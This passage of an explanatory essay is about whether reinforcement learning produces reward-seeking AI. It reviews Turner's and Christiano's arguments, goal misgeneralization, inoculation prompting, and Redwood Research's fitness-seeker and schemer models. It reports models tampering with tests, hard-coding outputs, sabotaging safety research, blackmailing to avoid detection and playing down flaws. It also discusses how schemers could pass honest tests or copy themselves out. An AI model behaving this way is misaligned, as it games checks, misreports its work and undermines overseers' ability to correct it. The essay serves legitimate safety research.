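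Pretraining can move a model up this table before reinforcement learning begins. How far is an empirical question, and a real network doesn't store its habits in two separate logits. The result also depends on the advantage of 0.1. If both kinds of reasoning received the same reward, the average change would be zero, and only chance would shift the balance between them.

A model can reason about its grader more and more often without being a reward optimizer. In the 2025 post, Turner lists four possible explanations for a mention of reward in a model's written reasoning. The model might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating pretraining text in which AIs talk about reward, wanting reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake. The 2022 essay argued only against the last.

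### Exploration and the convergence theorems

Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm ends up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner points out that if such theorems described real agents, a learning algorithm could force you to become a drug addict. His example is value iteration, a classic algorithm that stores an estimated value for every state and repeatedly updates each estimate using the values of the states that can follow.

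Suppose a drug ten steps away gives a reward of 100, staying home gives a reward of 1 per step, and the discount factor is 0.9. Going for the drug is worth 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35, and staying home forever is worth 10, so value iteration always ends with a policy that goes for the drug. Turner argues that real learners don't work this way, because any agent that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself. He therefore holds that an agent need not explore wireheading either, and that the convergence theorems do not apply "even in spirit".

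Value iteration is not a policy-gradient method, so theorems about policy gradients are a better test of the premise. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that softmax policy gradient converges to the best policy, with a shortfall in reward that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of updates. The proof assumes a separate logit for every action in every state, exact gradients, and a nonzero chance of starting in every state.

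Even under these conditions, the best action can become less likely for a while. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for pressing the button, 0.9 for tidying and 0.1 for idling, and chooses these actions with probabilities of 1%, 94% and 5%. With a learning rate of 0.4, an exact update raises the logit for tidying by about 0.015 and the logit for pressing by only about 0.0006, so pressing becomes less likely even though it earns the highest reward. In this example, the result of Mei and colleagues guarantees that once pressing is at least four times as likely as idling, its probability will rise from then on.

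Exact gradients also remove the problem of exploration, because they take account of actions that the policy has not tried, but real training has to sample. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) analyzes sampled updates in bandits, which are problems with a single state and a fixed set of actions. It proves that these updates stop any action's probability from falling faster than in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of steps. The policy therefore tries every action infinitely often and converges on the best one without added exploration. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the convergence result to any constant learning rate.

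These results weaken Turner's general point about theorems, but not his practical one. If an action's probability at step *t* is 1/*t*, the policy will take it only about 14 times on average in the first million steps. A bandit problem also has no states in which the agent is dead. Turner has said in discussion that it often makes no sense to consider the limit in which a real agent has overcome its exploration problems.

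In the same discussion, he gave the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II. Suppose a glitch in the game gave a reward of 1 million for a sequence of 300 precise actions. Even if the program had a 90% chance of getting each action right, it would complete the sequence about once in 50 trillion attempts. It would almost certainly never find the glitch during training, so it would not learn to exploit it.

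Christiano objects that missing a few spectacular opportunities for reward is not enough to make an agent pursue the task instead of reward. Reward would also have to match task completion almost perfectly in the situations the agent does meet, which he called an extremely strong condition. He could imagine it holding if reward tracked the task everywhere except where the AI had seized control of the reward. But if the two often differ slightly, an agent can get a little more reward by reasoning about the reward itself. In RLHF, for example, a model can almost always increase its reward by working out which answer the human will rate highest.

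Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, partly defended Turner. He argued that if reward and task go together in the first examples, an agent might come to want the task, the reward or both, and it is hard to predict which. An agent that wanted only the task might then deliberately avoid situations that would change its goals. Byrnes added that other parts of the training method, such as regularization, can favor a policy that earns slightly less reward.

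The table of updates partly supports both Turner and Christiano. If grader reasoning has an advantage of 0.01 instead of 0.1, it takes ten times as long to have the same effect, so a small advantage might make little difference in a short training run. But the advantage works in the same direction at every update, and the policy doesn't have to discover reasoning about the grader if its samples already include it. For language models, Christiano's objection is therefore stronger than Turner's premise, except where the extra reward depends on something the model is very unlikely to try.

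Even with enough exploration, the theorems guarantee only a high-scoring policy. To conclude from them that trained agents will seek reward, one also needs a reason to think that this policy gets its score by aiming at reward.

### Not by definition, or not at all

A single counterexample, such as the lookup table, is enough to establish Turner's correction. The prediction that capable agents will not primarily seek reward needs much more support, because defending it requires ruling out the ways in which they might come to do so. All four premises are therefore relevant to the prediction.

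| Premise | Needed to show that reward is not the goal by definition | Needed to show that agents will not primarily seek reward | Status for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward acts only through updates | Only in one example | Yes | True unless the model can see its score |
| Updates strengthen the computations behind the action | No | Yes | True as a tendency |
| Early computations concern the task, not reward | No | Yes | False, and withdrawn by Turner |
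| Real agents explore too little for the theorems | No | Yes, to answer arguments from the theorems | True of rewards that are hard to find, but not of reasoning that samples already contain |

Byrnes suggested at the time that Turner say agents won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward. This would have corrected the assumption that they must, without predicting that they won't. In the comments, Turner estimated a roughly 2–5% chance that agents would end up making decisions primarily on the basis of reward or something very close to it, and about a 60% chance that they would do so at least somewhat, as an end in itself.

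The correction was worth making in 2022 because some people treated reward-seeking as automatic. Turner's main example is "List of Lethalities", an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. But readers can easily mistake the correction for a prediction that trained agents will not seek reward. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed Turner's essay favorably, later regretted not saying more explicitly that reward-seeking is "totally compatible" with the essay's main point. He thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely, but not true by definition.

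The prediction still has some support for language models. Turner's remaining argument is that training selects equally strongly for seeking reward and for seeking whatever always accompanies it. In a maze like Mikulik's, where the exit is always red, training equally favors seeking reward, reaching the exit and approaching red things, so nobody should assume that an agent will adopt reward as its goal. Reward is still a possible goal, however, and imperfect graders make training favor it over the others.

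### Turner's position since 2025

In the 2025 post, Turner distinguishes three claims, where the original essay had distinguished two. The first is that reward is not by definition the optimization target, the second is that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals, and the third is that systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily optimize the reward signal. He stands by the first two and thinks the evidence so far supports the third.

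The post responds to people who had asked whether the widespread reward hacking by language models refuted the essay. Turner answers that nearly all of it is specification gaming, in which a model earns high reward through an unintended solution, such as writing the expected outputs of unit tests into a program, but leaves the reward mechanism alone. The 2022 essay was about agents that want the reward signal itself. Turner admits that he nearly made the same mistake as his readers and had begun drafting a post conceding that some of the essay's predictions were wrong.

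He now considers direct reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, for three reasons. Pretrained models may learn from their training text that smart AIs always try to get reward, come to see themselves as smart AIs, and act accordingly. Steering a model is easier than he expected, so someone who wanted a reward optimizer could probably make one. And language models know the concept of reward before reinforcement learning starts, so reward can strengthen a tendency to seek it.

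The point about steering concerns what developers could do on purpose, so it gives no reason to expect a reward optimizer from ordinary training. Turner suggests telling a model during training to complete tasks in order to maximize its numerical reward, and perhaps leaving that instruction out of the prompts used for the updates. The other two reasons do concern ordinary training, and they depend on what the pretraining text contains. Turner still expects that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and he has published criteria for deciding whether he was wrong.

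Some readers thought the post's distinction leaves out the most important cases. One commenter described OpenAI's o3 model as wanting to "solve the task" in a sense that includes tampering with tests, which is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. This commenter did not expect o3 to short-circuit its own reward if it could, but thought more capable models with the same tendency could be unsafe for much the same reasons as a pure reward optimizer. Another did not find it implausible that models would care about literal reward, since many people would probably try wireheading if it worked reliably. A third found literal reward-seeking "pretty crazy" unless a model had encountered an opportunity to overwrite its reward during training, and thought such an opportunity would be very hard to discover in a production system.

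## Experiments in which the same reward taught different goals

Turner's second premise is that an update strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. Researchers can test it by keeping the reward the same and changing another part of training, such as the levels of a game or the wording of a prompt. If the premise is right, agents that earn the same reward can end up with different goals. An early demonstration used a video game and came a year before Turner's essay.

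### Agents that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so an agent that ran right would get the same reward as one that looked for the coin.

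The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the enemies and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. It differs from specification gaming because the reward function was correct and the agents scored poorly on it.

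An agent that runs right will bump into many coins by accident. In a rerun of the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, and a policy that just moved or jumped right at random got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Small changes to the training levels changed the goal the agents learned. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it, and more randomization increased this further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to go for coins anywhere. The coin gave a reward in all of these runs, but some levels now rewarded going to the coin and not running past it, so training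 could reinforce one habit without the other.

The original agents were not even pursuing a mistaken prediction that they would find reward at the right-hand end. This can be checked because PPO also trains a value function, which estimates future reward. The value function was also wrong, since its estimates were high near the end of a level whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the end wall permeable, the policy ran through it in all 114 cases, even though the estimate was highest just before the wall. This fits the view that reward acts as a selection signal, since a PPO policy does not use the value function to choose actions.

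Other games gave similar results. Agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests with keys, and chests were twice as common as keys during training. When keys became twice as common as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. The agents pursued keys, which were only a means, although the designers rewarded only the end of opening chests. Marklund and colleagues analysed a different case, in which designers reward a means as if it were an end.

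Whether a policy that always runs right has a "goal" depends on the definition. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a policy's path: it is an agent heading for some target, or it is a device with a fixed response to whatever is in front of it. They count the policy as goal-directed if the first explanation makes the path more probable. In a small grid world, their method gave a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a simulated policy that kept walking to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 to one that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in CoinRun they use the word "goal" on the basis of the agents' competent behavior.

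### Cheating with and without permission

CoinRun agents start from random parameters, so they are weak evidence about language models, whose earlier training affects what a reward teaches them.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles as two program files, one for the answer and one containing the test. A model earned reward if the test passed, so it could either solve the puzzle or tamper with the files. Of eight models trained with GRPO, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then took models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated. After reinforcement learning with the same reward, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in more than 96% of the final tests, while Llama3.1-8B still did not cheat.

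The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen them, almost always disabled the check in the test file. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach, which the same test also rewarded.

Two models that learn the same trick may still differ in what else they learn. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes models trained at Anthropic on coding tasks with exploitable tests. The models learned to cheat, but they also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals, which nobody had trained them to do. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misconduct emergent misalignment.

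In other runs, MacDiarmid and colleagues added a line to the training prompt that framed the cheating as acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but the line reduced the broader misconduct by 75–90%, according to *Conditional misalignment* by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026). The models were tested without the line, so they were not simply following it. Anthropic has used this method, called inoculation prompting, in training Claude.

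Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated the result with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, and 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. The prompt hinted at two ways to cheat: ending the program before the tests ran, or writing the expected outputs into the code. For some models, the training prompt also called cheating "aligned behavior in this case". The researchers trained the models with GRPO, then scored each for misconduct on ten measures. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that detects misaligned AI. Models that learned to cheat without the added line scored between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the run. Models trained with the line also cheated, but scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

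Jose and Stastny also tried changing the model's opinion of cheating before reinforcement learning began. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents describing cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating, even under adversarial questioning. But this did not work as the approving line in the prompt during the updates had. After the model learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were 0.37 to 0.55, worse than without the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misconduct instead of breaking it.

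The result does not always replicate. Jose and Stastny mention a 2026 study by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from inoculation. In an experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models trained with a prompt that encouraged cheating still cheated in 23–45% of cases, depending on the test prompt. That experiment measured cheating itself, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues were trying to prevent the misconduct that came with it.

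### Why the training prompt matters

Two earlier studies examined inoculation in supervised fine-tuning, where no grader gives a reward. They are relevant because supervised fine-tuning makes every example response more likely, as REINFORCE does when every response has a return of 1 and there is no baseline. The main difference is that the model did not write the example responses.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to the one test shown. For some models, they added one of four instructions to each training prompt, asking for code that passes that test and fails on other inputs. They then tested all the models without the instructions, using two hidden tests to catch cheating. The models trained with these instructions cheated less and solved more problems than those trained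 without them. With two of the four instructions, they also solved more than the original model had. Four unrelated instructions, such as avoiding the language C#, worked much worse, so changing the prompt between training and testing does not by itself explain the effect.

A toy experiment by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, isolates the effect more cleanly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When each training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but often still used capitals. When the instruction mentioned capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but hardly ever used capitals. The training answers were the same in both cases, so the instruction determined which habit the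 model kept.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes a trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. In the two-action policy, the gradient for the action taken falls from 0.5 when its probability is 0.50 to 0.05 when its probability is 0.95, so the same reward changes the policy a tenth as much. If the prompt has already made the model likely to answer in Spanish, the update does little to strengthen its tendency to use Spanish.

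Tan and colleagues tested this idea by training Qwen2.5-7B to speak Spanish whenever the prompt called it Bob. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish in a second round of fine-tuning, although the phrase does not mention the language. A similar attempt with Alice and capital letters was less effective.

Wichers and colleagues found further support in most of their experiments. Instructions that produced more of the bad behavior before training tended to prevent it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But none of their instructions made Qwen-2-7B cheat before training, and the instructions still inoculated it. So surprise at the start of training can't be the whole explanation, although the model may have learned to follow the instructions during training.

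In an experiment on flattery, the inoculation prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Inoculation also made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to misbehave when asked to.

### Honest answers that taught cheating

The inoculation studies change the prompt and keep the bad answers, but Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) did roughly the opposite in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the tests was wrong. They told the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases for the wrong ones, and warned that otherwise it would get no reward. The model cheated 28% of the time. They threw those answers away, checked the rest partly by hand, and kept 146 honest solutions.

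They then fine-tuned the model on these solutions, all of which ended in an honest answer. When the training data included the original prompt, which encouraged cheating, the model cheated less afterwards. When the encouragement was removed, the model cheated significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind.

The likely cause is the reasoning before the answers. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intent to pass them. In one, the model considers writing code to get around the incorrect tests, then decides to implement the correct logic first. When the prompt no longer gives a reason for such thoughts, training teaches the model to have them unprompted, and sometimes it acts on them.

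Some of the effect could be subliminal, meaning that a model picks up traits from another model's text that are unrelated to the text's content. This seems to work best between closely related models, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same data. GPT-4o also cheated more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less. But in every model, removing the encouragement from the training prompts led to more cheating than leaving it in, so the effect is not purely subliminal.

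Turner, who had suggested that correct answers alone might not be enough, called the result a win for the idea that reward reinforces earlier computations. A commenter pointed out that this mixes two claims. The first is that rewarding an answer makes the written reasoning before it more common, which is almost bound to happen because the update makes the whole response more likely. The second is that reward strengthens the internal computation that caused the answer. In principle, the update could make the same tokens more likely through a different computation. The experiment is strong evidence for the first claim and only indirect evidence for the second, which is closer to Turner's premise.

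Nobody has shown how much of the effect would remain if the training data contained only the answers. Azarbal agreed that testing this would be valuable. The three researchers say their mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today, because developers do not normally remove an encouragement to cheat between generating answers and training on them.

### Habits that come back with the prompt

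Inoculation may teach a model to misbehave only in certain contexts, which tests may not cover. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. On ordinary questions, the model gave almost no misaligned answers, as an earlier study had found. When the researchers put the same questions inside a request for class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned.

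In a more extreme case, they mixed 90 training examples whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, models trained on these data called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when the test used the same answer format. With the training prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", inoculation worked in nine of ten runs, and most of those models gave the name in at most 1% of tests. But when the test included the training prompt, the rate was nearly 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could trigger the behavior. A different inoculation prompt had much narrower triggers, so it is hard to predict which contexts will bring back a trained behavior.

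These experiments used responses that the model hadn't written, most of which contained no reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues therefore tried conditions closer to reinforcement learning, using wrong answers to trivia questions. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the test included the inoculation prompt.

| Model | Training responses | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
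| GPT-4.1 | Another model's | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Its own | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model's, written without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model's, with the reasoning removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model's, with the reasoning kept | 3.1% |

Training on its own responses helped GPT-4.1. Reasoning helped DeepSeek-V3.1, perhaps because the reasoning explains that the user wanted a wrong answer. The Anthropic experiment used both, which may be why inoculation worked so well there. Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning, but MacDiarmid and colleagues saw a similar pattern after giving their cheating models ordinary safety training with human feedback. The misconduct disappeared in chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some agentic tests.

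It is unsurprising that the same reward can teach different goals, because the update rule raises the probability of a rewarded response given the text before it. Whether the change extends to other contexts depends on how the network generalizes. To know what a reward taught a model, we therefore need to know the prompt and reasoning that preceded the rewarded behavior as well as the behavior itself.

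### Why reward-seeking is still possible

The experiments support Turner's second premise, at least in the sense that the context and written reasoning around a rewarded action affect what a model learns. They also show that training on reward can produce goals other than reward, but they do not show that it usually does.

A reward-seeker could also produce the main inoculation result. A model that does whatever it believes its grader wants would cheat when the training prompt describes cheating as acceptable, because it would take this to be what the grader wants. It would behave well in a later test about blackmail, where nothing suggests that a grader would approve of blackmail. A model that had learned to follow instructions would do the same. The studies measured cheating and misconduct, and none of them made a model choose between reward and a finished task, as Turner's definition of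 a reward optimizer requires.

The researchers also designed these situations to separate one habit from another. In CoinRun, running right stopped being a good substitute for the coin once 2% of the levels penalized it. Training on a wide range of tasks should eliminate many such substitutes, because each will fail on some task. A habit of working out what the grader will accept could survive, since it scores well wherever the model judges the grader correctly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) expect more reinforcement learning to strengthen this habit for that reason.

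## The argument that training favours reward-seekers

Christiano, in his 2022 comment on Turner's essay, gave a general argument for expecting trained agents to seek reward. Once a system understands the world well, he wrote, a rule like "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" will tend to outperform a rule like "try to complete the task". Gradient descent selects for policies that earn more reward, so he expected it to arrive at the first rule eventually.

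Suppose a model trains on 1,000 coding tasks, and the tests are wrong in 30 of them. A policy that always writes the program the user wanted passes 970 tasks. A policy that always writes what it expects to pass the tests writes the same program in those 970 tasks but a different one in the other 30, so it passes all 1,000. Its average reward is higher by 0.03. With the learning rate from the earlier table of updates, reasoning about the grader would take about 4,500 updates to spread from 1% of responses to half of them.

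In a 2022 essay, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra imagined a model that developers train on a wide range of tasks using human feedback. Because the reviewers make mistakes, the model can get more reward by predicting their verdicts than by being honest and helpful, a strategy Cotra called "playing the training game". Ngo and colleagues argued in the same year that models that know they are in training will exploit flaws in the reward, and will consider whether anyone would notice. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the possible motives for this behavior in a 2023 report on scheming.

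The advantage depends on the model being able to predict its grader without losing much reward. Many developers penalize length, for example. If the penalty is 0.0001 per token and the model uses 300 tokens to think about the grader, it loses 0.03, which exactly cancels the gain in the coding example. A model that had learned to predict the grader in a few words, or without writing anything down, would keep the gain.

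### Goals that go along with reward

Turner's main reply is that training selects equally strongly for reward and for whatever always accompanies it, as in the argument about the maze with the red exit. A trash robot that wants reward and one that wants trash in the bin would get the same updates, as long as the grader never makes a mistake.

Some researchers turn this kind of tie into a probability. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed in 2023 that an agent is equally likely to learn any of the reward functions that lead to optimal performance in training, where "reward function" means the goal the agent ends up with. If wanting reward is one of 20 goals that fit the training data, it would have a 5% chance on this assumption. But the result depends on how one counts the goals. Splitting "trash in the bin" into a separate goal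 for each kind of trash would lower the chance of reward-seeking without changing anything about the robot. A commenter on a later post made this objection to counting arguments in general, saying they are invalid unless they rest on facts about which solutions neural networks tend to find.

The tie also ends wherever the grader and the task diverge. In the coding example, a policy that wants to solve the user's problem loses reward on 30 of 1,000 tasks, and training steadily favours any policy that scores higher. Turner's reply therefore doesn't show that the developer's intended goal will survive training with an imperfect grader.

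It still counts against Christiano's conclusion, because a policy that only aims to pass the tests also scores 1,000. It need not know that passing tests produces a number, or that the number changes its parameters. Wrong tests make training favour passing tests over solving problems, but they do not make it favour seeking reward over passing tests. For training to favour seeking reward, the developer would have to use other graders as well. If a reward model scores some answers and a rubric scores others, a policy that only aims to pass tests has no goal in those tasks. It needs either a separate habit for each grader or a more general goal that covers them all.

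### Genetic fitness

Turner also compares training with evolution, as Mikulik did. Natural selection didn't produce animals that try to maximize copies of their genes. People want food, sex, friends and the well-being of their children, all of which tended to spread their genes in the past. Many now use contraception, which shows that they pursue these things and not reproduction itself.

Evolution is good evidence that a selection process can produce intelligent agents that pursue something other than the selection criterion. But the analogy is weak evidence about language models, because animals had no concept of genetic fitness while evolution was shaping their desires. Even people acquired the concept only after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, so evolution has had about six or seven generations to favour anyone who adopted fitness as a goal. A language model has usually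 been trained on text about reward and graders before reinforcement learning begins, and it then goes through thousands of updates.

The comparison does support Turner in one respect. Most people who learn about genetic fitness do not adopt it as a goal, so knowing the selection criterion is not enough to make an agent pursue it. For a policy that knows about reward to start pursuing it, its thoughts about reward have to affect some of its actions in training, and those actions have to score better than the alternatives.

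### The behavioral selection model

Turner and Christiano agree that reward strengthens some computations more than others, but disagree about which ones. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, put both views into a single framework in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, published in December 2025. Its central idea is that we should expect AIs to have patterns of thought that lead to behavior that causes training to keep those patterns.

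A cognitive pattern, in their terms, is any computation inside the model that affects its actions, such as the trash robot's rule for grabbing trash near the center of its view. A pattern has a lot of influence if removing it would greatly change the model's actions across many contexts. A motivation is a pattern that favors whatever actions it predicts will lead to some result. The result could be long-term power, or just a closing bracket after every opening bracket.

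The definition covers any behavior, since one can always say that a model was motivated to do what it did. Mallen and Shlegeris accept this, and say that describing a model's motivations is a way to predict its behavior without making claims about its internal workings.

They then draw a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. For a coding agent whose reward combines test results with a reward model's score, the main path is:

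actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power

Deployment is when people use the AI for real work. One can find how strongly training favors a pattern by working out which actions the pattern would choose, then tracing their effects to see how much influence it ends up with.

For example, suppose an agent's program is run on ten tests, one of which is wrong, and each test is worth 1 point. A reward model adds up to 5 points. It gives all 5 only to answers that sound completely certain, and gives 4 to an answer that expresses doubt.

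| Motivation | Tests passed | Reward-model score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the developer intended | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Pass every test | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Pass every test and sound certain | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Get high reward | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Gain long-term power by reaching deployment | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The intended motivation earns the least reward because the grader is flawed. Three quite different motivations earn the highest possible reward, so behaviour in training is weak evidence of motives.

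These three correspond to the families of motivation that Mallen and Shlegeris consider the fittest. Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or something just before it on the graph, such as reward. Schemers want something that comes after deployment, such as long-term power, and get high reward because doing so helps them reach that goal. Kludges are mixtures of narrower motivations, such as passing every test and sounding certain, that together earn the highest reward even though reward is not the goal.

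An agent can also be motivated by something on a side branch of the graph. Suppose it wants a high number in the log file where the developer's software records its reward. If it can raise that number only by doing well on the tests, training will favour this motivation as much as reward-seeking. If it can edit the file without changing the reward that the training algorithm uses, it will do that instead, and the update won't reinforce the motivation. A motivation's fitness therefore depends on what the agent can do, and can change as the agent becomes more capable or gets new tools.

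Kludges have a disadvantage on unfamiliar tasks. In a new kind of environment, a model may be able to predict what would score well but have no specific habit that makes it act on that prediction. Mallen and Shlegeris expect training updates to strengthen more general motivations in such cases, much as language models learn general patterns when they have too much text to memorize. But if a developer uses only a few kinds of grader, a few specific habits may be enough.

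The causal graph does not distinguish between motivations that earn the same reward, so predicting which one develops depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, meaning all the other influences on a network's motivations. Pretraining is one, since many models probably finish reinforcement learning without trying some of the cheating that would have earned reward. A single goal that applies everywhere may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of habits. Habits are faster, however, because the model need not reason from a goal to an action each time. Developers can also describe the intended motivation so often in the training text that it starts with a large advantage.

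Nobody has measured the relative strength of these influences. The model helps explain why two people can agree about how training works and still predict different motives, but it does not show that either is right.

It also leaves out part of how companies develop AI. They test an AI before deploying it, and if they dislike the results, they change the training and try again. An AI that seeks reward even when that means causing harm may fail those tests, so reward-seeking isn't necessarily the fittest motivation once the graph includes testing. Mallen has since said that the model's most important omission is reflection, in which an AI might think about its own motivations and revise them. He thinks reflection could turn out to be the main cause of what advanced AIs want. Human motives are a precedent, because culture has shaped many of them in ways that genetic selection alone does not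 explain.

### Seeking reward, return or influence

If reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that works in every training environment, then other goals with the same properties are plausible too. Mallen makes this argument in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), which divides these goals into several types.

The classic reward-seeker wants high reward for the current episode. Mallen defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which need not be the same as one conversation. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for its code and then gives a separate reward for an honest report on whether the code cheats. The report is a new episode, so a reward-seeker could cheat in the code and confess in the report, seeking reward both times.

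A return-seeker cares about only one action at a time and wants the rewards that follow it to be high. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of a response, in which case the two motivations lead to the same behavior. The behavior differs if rewards arrive along the way. An action late in an episode cannot change the rewards that came before it, so a return-seeker has no interest in protecting them.

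An influence-seeker wants its patterns of thought to keep determining what the AI does. It will give up reward if necessary, so what Mallen calls an honest test can distinguish it from a reward-seeker. In this test, developers truthfully offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. The reward-seeker accepts, even though it knows the developers may then retrain it, while the influence-seeker refuses because accepting would expose it.

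Because of the clipping in PPO, a pattern that produces rare, large returns may also lose influence to one that produces steady, smaller returns, even if the first has a higher average return. For example, an action that returns 100 one time in twenty has a higher average return than an action that always returns 1. But PPO limits how far one batch of samples can raise an action's probability, so the rare success strengthens the first action much less than the size of the return would suggest.

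Developers could accidentally turn one type of fitness-seeker into another. If they identify a reward-seeker with a test that makes it an honest offer, then train against its answers, they may get a model that wants only to do the task. They may also get a reward-seeker that no longer believes such offers, or an influence-seeker that knows not to accept them. Any of the three would pass the test next time.

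In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a May 2026 follow-up from Redwood Research, Mallen says that current models' misbehaviour increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. The models write expected test results into their code, train on test data and play down problems in their work. Mallen also calls this behaviour still somewhat incoherent, and a kludge of habits could produce all of it.

The follow-up suggests a way to tell a fitness-seeker from a model with a kludge of habits. A fitness-seeker has the general skill of pursuing whatever the grader rewards. If the developer changes the grader, the model only needs to learn what the new one rewards, and should adapt after a few examples. If it trusts its developers, a description of the new reward in the prompt might be enough. A model with a kludge of habits would have to acquire a new habit. The test is imperfect because a model that is good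 at following instructions would also adapt quickly to a description.

### Reward as an end and as a means

Cotra calls models that seek reward terminally, for its own sake, sycophants. Those that seek it instrumentally, for instance to avoid modification, are schemers.

Byrnes has given an example of how instrumental reward-seeking could arise under a process like evolution. An animal wants as many raspberries as possible to be eaten, and its offspring inherit this desire. If the animal understood evolution, it would spend some time eating raspberries, but it would also try to have as many descendants as it could, since they would eat raspberries too. It would be pursuing genetic fitness only as a means of getting more raspberries eaten.

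Both motives can produce the same responses and rewards throughout training, in which case the updates don't distinguish between them. One motive could still be more likely than the other for several reasons.

There are many possible long-term goals, and almost any of them would give a capable model a reason to seek reward. This is a reason to expect instrumental reward-seeking, but it's another counting argument and has the same weakness as the one about trash in the bin.

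Instrumental reward-seeking also takes more reasoning. The model has to keep track of its real goal, remember that reward is only a means, and be ready to stop seeking reward when something else would serve the goal better. If such an occasion never comes up in training, the machinery for noticing it does nothing useful. Redwood Research suggests that this machinery may then degrade, leaving a model that seeks reward or influence for its own sake. A schemer trained for a long time could thus become a terminal reward-seeker.

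A schemer may also lose out when its goal competes with reward. It might deliberately do poor work on safety research, or try to copy itself out of the company's computers, and it could misjudge whether anyone is watching. Training or testing would then weaken it, so Mallen and Shlegeris count schemers as less than perfectly fit in practice. They also point out that a model need not scheme for the same goal in every context. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, rarely schemes, but it has done so to protect its concern for animals in some contexts and its commitment to avoiding harm in others.

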